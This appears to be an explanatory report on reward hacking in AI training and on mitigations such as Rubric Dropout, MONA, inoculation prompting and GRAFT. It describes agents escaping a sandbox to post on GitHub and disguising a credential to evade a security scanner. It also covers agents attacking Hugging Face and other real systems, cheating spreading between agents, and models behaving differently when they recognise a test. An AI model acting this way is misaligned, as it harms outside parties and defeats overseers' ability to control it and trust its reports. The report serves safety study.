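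A modest change in the mix could do this. For example, a user might ask about a risky business plan, and the model could answer frankly or flatteringly.

| Answer | Primary signal | User ratings | Total with 30% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

At 30%, training favors the frank answer. At 40%, it favors flattery, even though the primary signal still counts for more than the ratings.

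OpenAI tested the update before release, but none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. But the user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward, so it was unlikely to reveal that this feedback was misleading.

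Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

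The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A person who rates an answer immediately can't yet know how the advice will turn out. OpenAI's account of the cause is plausible but provisional, because OpenAI calls it an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy would go away.

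### Agents that keep trying

The GPT-4o update changed a model's weights, but the problems OpenAI reported in July 2026 came partly from letting a model work for longer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

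In one case, OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the result on GitHub.

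In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential and openly said it did so to keep the scanner from recognising it. Each step could look harmless to a safeguard that checks one action at a time.

Persistence matters even if no single attempt is likely to succeed. If each attempt to get past a restriction has a one-in-1,000 chance, an agent that makes ten attempts succeeds about 1% of the time, while one that makes 1,000 succeeds about 63% of the time. In a short test, the second agent would therefore look nearly as safe as the first.

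Some of this may not come from a desire for reward. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. An agent that forgets a rule can break it while trying to be helpful. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, then restored limited access with new tests and closer monitoring.

### The cybersecurity incidents disclosed in July 2026

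The most serious cases became known the same month. On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

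The agents were trying to get a good score. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), within four hours they developed a cheat that worked across the benchmark, then spent days working together on ways to get the scorer to accept it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI on the outside inquiry described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The inquiry is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence of how they came to behave that way.

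Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and later found a fourth, from January. In each, Claude was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake by the people running the exercise had left it connected. Each run involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to hide what it had done.

In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its targets were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

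Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude seemed to have believed that everything was simulated, but it changed its view after further work. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the exercise, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When the researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's stated belief therefore explains less of its behaviour than it first appeared to.

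Agents behaved similarly in other tests. Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems before release, and Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online.

### Did reward hacking in training contribute?

The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* hypothesizes that imperfect training rewarded models more, on balance, for finishing a task than for leaving it unfinished to respect a safeguard, so they learned to finish. This would explain why agents attack an outside company to get a benchmark answer.

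Several facts support it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists reward hacking in training and evaluations among its lessons for alignment. In May, two months before the attack, OpenAI's agents in training found a way to message one another for help with hard tasks, some of which they couldn't solve without cheating. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus attacked outside targets in simulations after learning to cheat in training.

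Anthropic's investigation of its own training gives the hypothesis less support. The company found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. Such reasoning did occur during reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. This finding applies to how the model interpreted evidence, so it doesn't rule out that training rewarded recklessness, the model's willingness to keep pursuing a task despite possible harm.

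Reward hacking in training therefore plausibly contributed to these incidents, but nobody has shown that it caused any particular one. Proper isolation would also have prevented the Anthropic cases, whatever the models had learned.

Evidence from ordinary use is weaker still. The project behind the essay, Reward Hacking in the Wild, has published 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. The essay describes the collection as examples of reward hacking, but only 217 of the reports (6%) have that label in the project's own data. The most common label is overeagerness, at 43%. A language model assigned the labels, and nobody has verified the reports. They show what users complain about, but not how often or why agents cheat.

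### How one agent's cheat reaches others

The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a cheat with one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The models' weights were fixed, so any change in behaviour came from their inputs.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code that treated test inputs specially and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task. An agent could honestly report the faulty test, or submit correct code and fail. It could also cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

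In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The table combines results from four experiments, all using gpt-5.6-luna, so comparisons between some rows are only rough.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
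| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where the next agent could still read them, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there went on to cheat.

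Vaid suggests that the label may act as permission or that the record may supply a method that works, and there is evidence for both. When agents working alone read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any example. But many agents also copied cheats that the record had marked as rejected, which suggests that a working example matters even without approval. The cheat is the only code in the record that passes the faulty test.

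Models differed greatly. Seeing an accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

A warning from an honest teammate helped most when it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record showed it had been accepted.

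Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and none of the code was labelled "accepted". One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

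The 44% figure probably overstates a neighbour's influence. A problem that is easy to cheat on would increase cheating by both an agent and its neighbours, even if they didn't copy one another. Some agents also cheated before any neighbour had. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are stronger evidence of cause and effect.

Agents did not always keep cheating. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with 39% cheating compared with 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work. Still,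 they show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

### What the latest tests measure

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

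| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, small differences mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

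OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November, are more mixed. The model scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. It also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

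Signs of this kind make a low cheating rate hard to interpret. Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests. If it cheats at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it doesn't, the measured rate is

qa + (1 − q)b

A cheating rate of 0.8% in testing could come from a model that cheats on 0.8% of tasks, whether or not it recognises them as tests. It could also come from a model that recognises 96% of its tests, never cheats on those, and cheats on 20% of all other tasks. In use, where nothing looks like a test, the second model would cheat 25 times as often as the first. There is no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is like the second model, but Gray Swan's figure alone can't rule that out.

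Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might hold back on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had also called its environment simulated in the original incident, wrongly. The UK AI Security Institute saw a related pattern when it replayed its own incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

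Test instructions also affect how much models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. In the baseline runs, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Stricter instructions, which listed forbidden methods and threatened failure, cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure. Cheating can therefore become less frequent but harder to detect. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's similar warning that more capable models could cheat less visibly and do more harm even if they cheat no more often.

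### Can a flawed model pass its faults to the next?

Developers now use models to write training tasks, check them and score the attempts. If a model tends to cheat or to overlook cheating, it may leave loopholes in these tasks. The next model trained on them could learn to exploit the loopholes and then write worse tasks itself.

The first step is well supported, since models do write faulty tasks. For *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, people reviewed synthetic scenarios, some designed to have a loophole and others designed to have none. Of those designed to have a loophole, 88% worked reliably as intended, compared with only 64% of those designed to have none. Not every fault is a loophole, but writing a task without one was evidently harder.

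A checking model can also miss problems. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, those given the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. These monitors looked for harmful actions rather than checking training tasks, but a model that checks tasks could be misled by a bad argument in the same way.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes the closest example of a fault reaching later models, OpenAI's harmless "goblins" case. A quirk of the reward shaped a model's outputs. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on such outputs, and several models came to share the quirk. IBM found that a model can learn to cheat by imitating one that cheats well, which suggests that more serious faults could spread the same way.

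Whether faults would then grow from one generation to the next is another matter. As a simple model, let f be the share of training tasks with a serious loophole, and let each generation of models produce

f_next = c + hf

Here c is the share of new loopholes that would appear anyway, and h is the strength of inheritance. If c is 2% and h is 0.5, the share rises from 2% to 3%, then 3.5%, and levels off at 4%. If h is 0.9, it levels off at 20%. Unless h is below 1, the share keeps growing until something else stops it. Nobody knows the value of h for a real developer, and Vaid describes the lasting effect of accepted cheats that enter a training set as an open problem.

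Anthropic found that biased reasoning has generally decreased across its production models since the Claude 4 series, with the lowest rates in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. This trend suggests that at least one fault is not growing unchecked. Anthropic's researchers think updated training environments are responsible, and in their experiments, adding more alignment training reduced the fault. But Anthropic measured biased reasoning only after the incidents had drawn attention to it.

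## Which changes to the loop reduce the risks, and what do they cost?

If newer environments did make Anthropic's models less biased, developers can reduce some faults by changing the loop. They can change the grader, how far back from a result they assign credit, what the model reads about cheating, which weights change when the model cheats, and the mix of tasks. Each change reduces some failures but not others.

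### Scoring a different part of the rubric each time

If a fixed rubric awards a point for "well organised" on every question at every training step, a model can earn that point each time by opening its answer with a tidy list, whatever the list contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random share of the criteria before calculating the rewards for a question, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to that question on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another, and makes a new random selection at the next training step.

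A rubric for the burn question might have five equally weighted criteria: cool water, no ice, a loose dressing, when to see a doctor, and good organisation. If the program drops two, the remaining three can be any of ten subsets. A plain answer might cover only cool water and when to see a doctor. A tidy answer adds headings to the plain one, while a fuller answer instead adds the advice to avoid ice and use a loose dressing.

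| Criteria that count | Plain answer | Tidy answer | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five (no dropout) | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Water, ice, organisation | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Water, doctor, dressing | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Water, doctor, organisation | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |

The tidy answer beats the plain one in six of the ten subsets, and the fuller answer beats the plain one in nine. Dropout often removes a lead that depends on one criterion but rarely removes a broader one. On average, though, it reduces every criterion's contribution by the same proportion, so it doesn't directly favour content over headings. Yang and colleagues suspect that the added noise slows the learning of shortcuts, but they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

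They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to separate benchmark questions. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, too much to score every answer in training. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest model, in per cent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

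| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a better model than using dropout and continuing to train. But finding the peak requires a better judge or some other warning sign, while dropout requires one changed line of code and no extra calls to the judge. Dropping about 60% of the criteria left the medical model slightly worse than dropping none.

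Near-duplicate criteria make the method less effective, because after one criterion about headings is dropped, a second can keep rewarding them. When Yang and colleagues dropped similar criteria together, scores late in training rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

However, almost every configuration had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. With half the criteria dropped independently, it scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Chance could therefore explain the medical gains, but it is less likely to explain the seven-point gain in science.

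Dropout also can't supply a missing criterion. If nothing in the rubric penalizes false claims, no subset of it will either.

### Letting a program check what it can

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Huawei, intended to make the grader harder to fool. The method scores answers to questions about images. If a question asks what time a station clock shows, a language model first extracts the time stated in the answer, without seeing the clock or the correct time. A program then compares that time with the correct one. A judge model scores only the criteria that no program can check, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference text.

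Hiding the clock from the judge prevents it from reading the time itself and giving credit to an answer that never states it. Hiding the correct time from the extractor prevents it from copying that time instead of reporting what the answer says. The rubric also separates essential criteria from additional ones. An answer that clearly fails an essential criterion scores zero, so a good explanation can't make up for the wrong time.

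Yu and colleagues tested the grader on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. The last three columns show how often it wrongly gave credit to three kinds of faulty answer.

| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
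| Nothing hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

A developer who tested these graders only on ordinary answers would see almost no difference in accuracy. The differences on faulty answers are also modest, but they can matter because training can reinforce the same mistake thousands of times. Even the full method gave credit to 18% of the answers written to fool it.

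Yu and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of questions. It averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks before training, 76.4 to 77.4 after ordinary RLVR, and 77.7 to 78.2 after training with the new method. The rubrics also gave credit for intermediate steps, so these gains don't show that the protections worked. The researchers also used the same benchmarks to choose each run's best checkpoint.

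The method takes a lot of preparation. Several frontier models write the rubrics, and the grader trains on about 18,000 examples. A program could check 61% of the criteria in those examples, but it could probably check far fewer for advice to a worried patient.

### Keeping later results from rewarding earlier steps

Even with better rubrics, pairwise judging and distance penalties, the final score still rewards every step that led to it, so an agent can learn exploits that take several steps. For example, it might write weak tests, which brings no reward in itself, and then write poor code that passes them. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method that removes the reward for such preparation.

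At each step, an overseer, either a person or a model, considers the agent's action and forecasts how useful it will be. The forecast becomes part of the reward for that step, and later results send no credit back. An action's credit is therefore no longer its whole return:

MONA credit for an action = Rₜ₊₁ + Aₜ

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the immediate reward and Aₜ is the overseer's approval. The overseer looks ahead, but the training procedure doesn't.

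Suppose the agent's code passes thorough tests half the time and trivial tests every time. The agent earns 1 point for passing and no immediate reward for writing the tests. An overseer who reads the tests might give 0.8 points for thorough ones and 0.2 for trivial ones.

| First step | Credit in ordinary training (γ = 1) | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Write trivial tests | 1.0 | 0.2 |

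Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests, while MONA favours thorough ones. Under MONA, the agent still earns a point when its code passes, but that point no longer rewards its choice of tests.

If an agent switches off a log so that it can cheat later, the overseer only has to see no good reason for switching it off, and doesn't have to recognise the scheme. MONA is designed to change which policy is best, whereas potential-based bonuses, which also reward individual steps, leave the best policy unchanged even if that policy cheats.

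Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on language models that wrote tests and then code. Under ordinary training, the models wrote tests that were too easy, and MONA prevented this. The researchers also tested MONA in a simple grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

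MONA doesn't help when the whole exploit fits into one step. An agent that deletes a failing test and immediately gets full marks needs no reward from later steps. MONA's protection therefore depends on how developers divide the work into steps. If one step is an hour of unsupervised work, an agent can carry out an entire scheme within it.

An action can also get credit for later results through the overseer. If the overseer waits to see how an action turns out, or relies on a value estimate fitted to past results, it will start to give high forecasts to actions that prepare successful cheats. An agent can also learn to make its actions sound more useful than they are, since the forecast is now part of its reward.

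MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Suppose an unusual experiment would lead to a result worth 0.9, but the overseer forecasts only 0.3. A familiar experiment would lead to a result worth 0.6, which the overseer forecasts correctly. MONA trains the agent to choose the familiar experiment, while ordinary training could discover the better one. This could be a serious loss in research, where the TASTE study found that even experts often disagree about which proposals are better.

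Supervision also takes more work. A software repair with 64 turns might need 64 forecasts instead of one run of the tests. The published experiments used two-step tasks and small grids, so they don't show how much ability a long-running agent would lose.

### Telling the model that the cheat is allowed

Developers can also leave the reward alone and try to change what the model learns from cheating. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling a coding model to "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". The developer removes this instruction after training.

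When the prompt tells the model to cheat, a model that cheats is following instructions. Training then needs to change the model's weights less, because the prompt already makes cheating likely. It is also less likely to teach the model that it is an assistant that breaks rules. In four experiments with supervised fine-tuning, models trained this way picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and still learned most of the intended skills.

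In an Anthropic study, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also began to lie about its goals. Adding one line to the training prompt saying that such hacking was acceptable reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the models still hacked more than 99% of the time in training. The line helped whether the models had learned about the hacks from invented documents or from prompts.

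The Decoder reports that strict prompts against hacking made the models more likely to sabotage work and lie. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for a forbidden act trains it to disobey as well as to cheat.

If a model has permission to cheat only during training, it can learn to cheat when told to without learning to cheat in general, which is what critics may worry about. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method can also reduce hacking after training, when the permission is gone.

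This reply is only partly reassuring, because ordinary tasks may contain text that resembles permission. In Vaid's experiments, some agents cheated merely because they read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A model trained with explicit permission might be even more sensitive to such text, though Vaid didn't test this. A model that spends its training cheating also gets little practice at solving the tasks, so it ends up less able to solve them.

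Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes a related approach. The developer would give the model a fairly harmless desire for a high score, so that rewarding a cheat would strengthen this desire rather than a worse one. Once the model was in use, the developer would satisfy the desire so that the model had less reason to cheat. This works only if the model still has good motives once it has the score it wants.

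### Putting the cheat in weights that developers can delete

Developers often use a monitor, a program or model that flags cheating, and subtract points from flagged attempts. But an agent can then earn more by cheating in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use a monitor without rewarding evasion. Anthropic's alignment blog published the work on 19 October 2026, and a MediaPost report from the next day, *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave*, is probably about it. Most of the researchers belong to MATS, a research training programme, and one works at Anthropic.

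*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A small model earned 1 point for correctly giving the colour of a banana and 0.1 points for each use of a word such as "actually" or "indeed". A monitor recognised "actually" but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to use "indeed" instead.

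GRAFT adds two sets of weights to the model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an attempt to cheat, the training update changes only the set to delete. Otherwise it changes both sets. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by evading it. After training, the developer deletes the second set, which ideally removes the cheating.

In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned both a solution and the function that tested it, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number can be used only once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

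With a penalty, the model stopped replacing tests but removed the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved. With GRAFT, the model replaced tests in up to 38% of attempts during training, but it hardly cheated once the researchers deleted the extra weights. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers used the extra weights but ignored the monitor, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the deletion, so the extra weights alone don't explain the result. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating in the same test but didn't eliminate it.

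It is less clear why deleting these weights also removes cheats that the monitor missed. One possible explanation is that the model in this test had already found an easy, unpenalized cheat, so training did little to push it toward others. That doesn't explain the result in some of the smaller tests, where the model used both detected and undetected cheats throughout training.

GRAFT often teaches the intended task less well than a penalty does. Some useful learning ends up in the weights that the developer deletes, and if the agent cheats on every attempt, there are no honest attempts to reinforce. The method also includes some training with the deletable weights switched off, preferably on tasks without loopholes. When Ward and colleagues left out this training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six toy environments.

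The chosen tasks were also ones in which penalties were known to fail, and the reinforcement learning experiments used simple programs as monitors. In another experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model learned by imitating recorded coding agents, half of which had cheated. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while a model that had imitated only honest attempts cheated on about 30% of them. But each method had only one training run, and imitation doesn't test whether a model would learn to evade the monitor.

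### Rewarding good traits

If training a model to cheat can make it dishonest elsewhere, training it to be honest might also have wider effects. In June 2026, OpenAI published a test of this idea by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They built realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education to measure and train traits including truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk, and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). They rewarded these traits through reinforcement learning, then checked whether behaviour also improved outside the situations used in training.

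OpenAI reports that training models on "beneficial traits" improved their results across a broad range of alignment tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models safer*, even small amounts of this training had broad effects and made models harder to manipulate. If the result holds for other models, developers could add this training to a large run with little extra compute.

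The result doesn't settle which traits to reward. OpenAI says the traits are a starting point for research, and that decisions about what values AI should have need input from society. OpenAI reports that trait scores rose from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026, but these models differ in many other ways, so the rise is weak evidence for this method.

Truthfulness and fairness are also open-ended qualities, and a model can learn to imitate them. For example, when Anthropic rewarded a model for honesty, the model learned to add too many disclaimers.

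Good scores on alignment tests can be misleading too. Anthropic found that one type of alignment training reduced misbehaviour on the tests it targeted but not in separate automated audits. Such training can do harm by hiding the remaining problem. Behaviour in situations very different from the training data did improve with other material, including documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have), stories about admirable AI systems, and conversations about difficult ethical choices. Teaching the model to explain why one action was better than another worked better than only showing it good behaviour.

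### Repairing the training environments

Removing the loopholes before a model can learn from them is more direct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an attempt to do this across a large company. In February 2026, a model called Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also using disclaimers to game the honesty reward. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

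By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration mistakes, and allowed them back only after repair. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, and it added protections because penalizing suspect reasoning can teach a model to conceal it.

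Tasks with no honest solution also need fixing, because a model can earn reward on them only by cheating. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each cybersecurity challenge has a solution. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that the model has no access. The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network and the model can get online.

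Faults can get past every stage of checking. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Suppose 100 environments are faulty, the automatic monitors flag 80 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss eight of those warnings. The model then trains on the 20 faulty environments that the monitors missed and the eight that reviewers dismissed, 28 in total.

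Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic deliberately trained on hackable environments, behaved worse in simulated attacks than any released model Anthropic tested. Anthropic thinks its repairs are a major reason for the difference. That is plausible, but the released models differ from Hacker-Opus in other ways too.

### Reading what the agents did

Some faults become visible only when somebody reads the records of agents at work, which can take a lot of reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four break-ins. The search missed a group of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, which included the fourth break-in.

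Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning, for signs of internet access. Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total, and found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

This is good evidence about break-ins, but not about reward hacking in general. A search for web addresses won't find an agent that weakened a test or padded a medical answer. A model that reads transcripts can also accept another model's bad reasoning, as the monitors in Anthropic's tests did with Mythos 5.

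Reading transcripts afterwards can't undo what an agent has done, so Anthropic also built a classifier to detect escape attempts during training. It designed the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while building it. It has also added a pre-release test, a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution, so a model must either give up or break the rules.

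| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Shortcuts that satisfy the same few criteria everywhere | Missing criteria; a slower decline in quality | Very small, unless too many criteria drop out |
| Program checks and hidden information | Undeserved credit from the judge | Criteria that no program can check | Detailed rubrics and a specially trained grader |
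| MONA | Schemes in which early steps prepare a later cheat | Cheats within one step; persuasive actions | Frequent oversight and the loss of strategies the overseer can't foresee |
| Inoculation prompting | Cheating that spreads to lying or sabotage | Cheating itself, especially when a prompt seems to allow it | Less practice at honest solutions |
| GRAFT | Cheats that a model learns in order to evade a penalty | Undetected cheats that the deleted weights don't capture | Often weaker performance on the intended task |
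| Beneficial-trait training | Poor behaviour in situations outside training | Traits that a model only imitates | Extra training tasks and a reliable way to score character |
| Environment repair | Loopholes and tasks that reward only cheating | Faults that monitors miss or reviewers dismiss | Staff time and delays to training |
| Transcript review | Misbehaviour that scores don't reveal | Actions the search doesn't look for or the reader misjudges | Computing time, and discovery only after the event |
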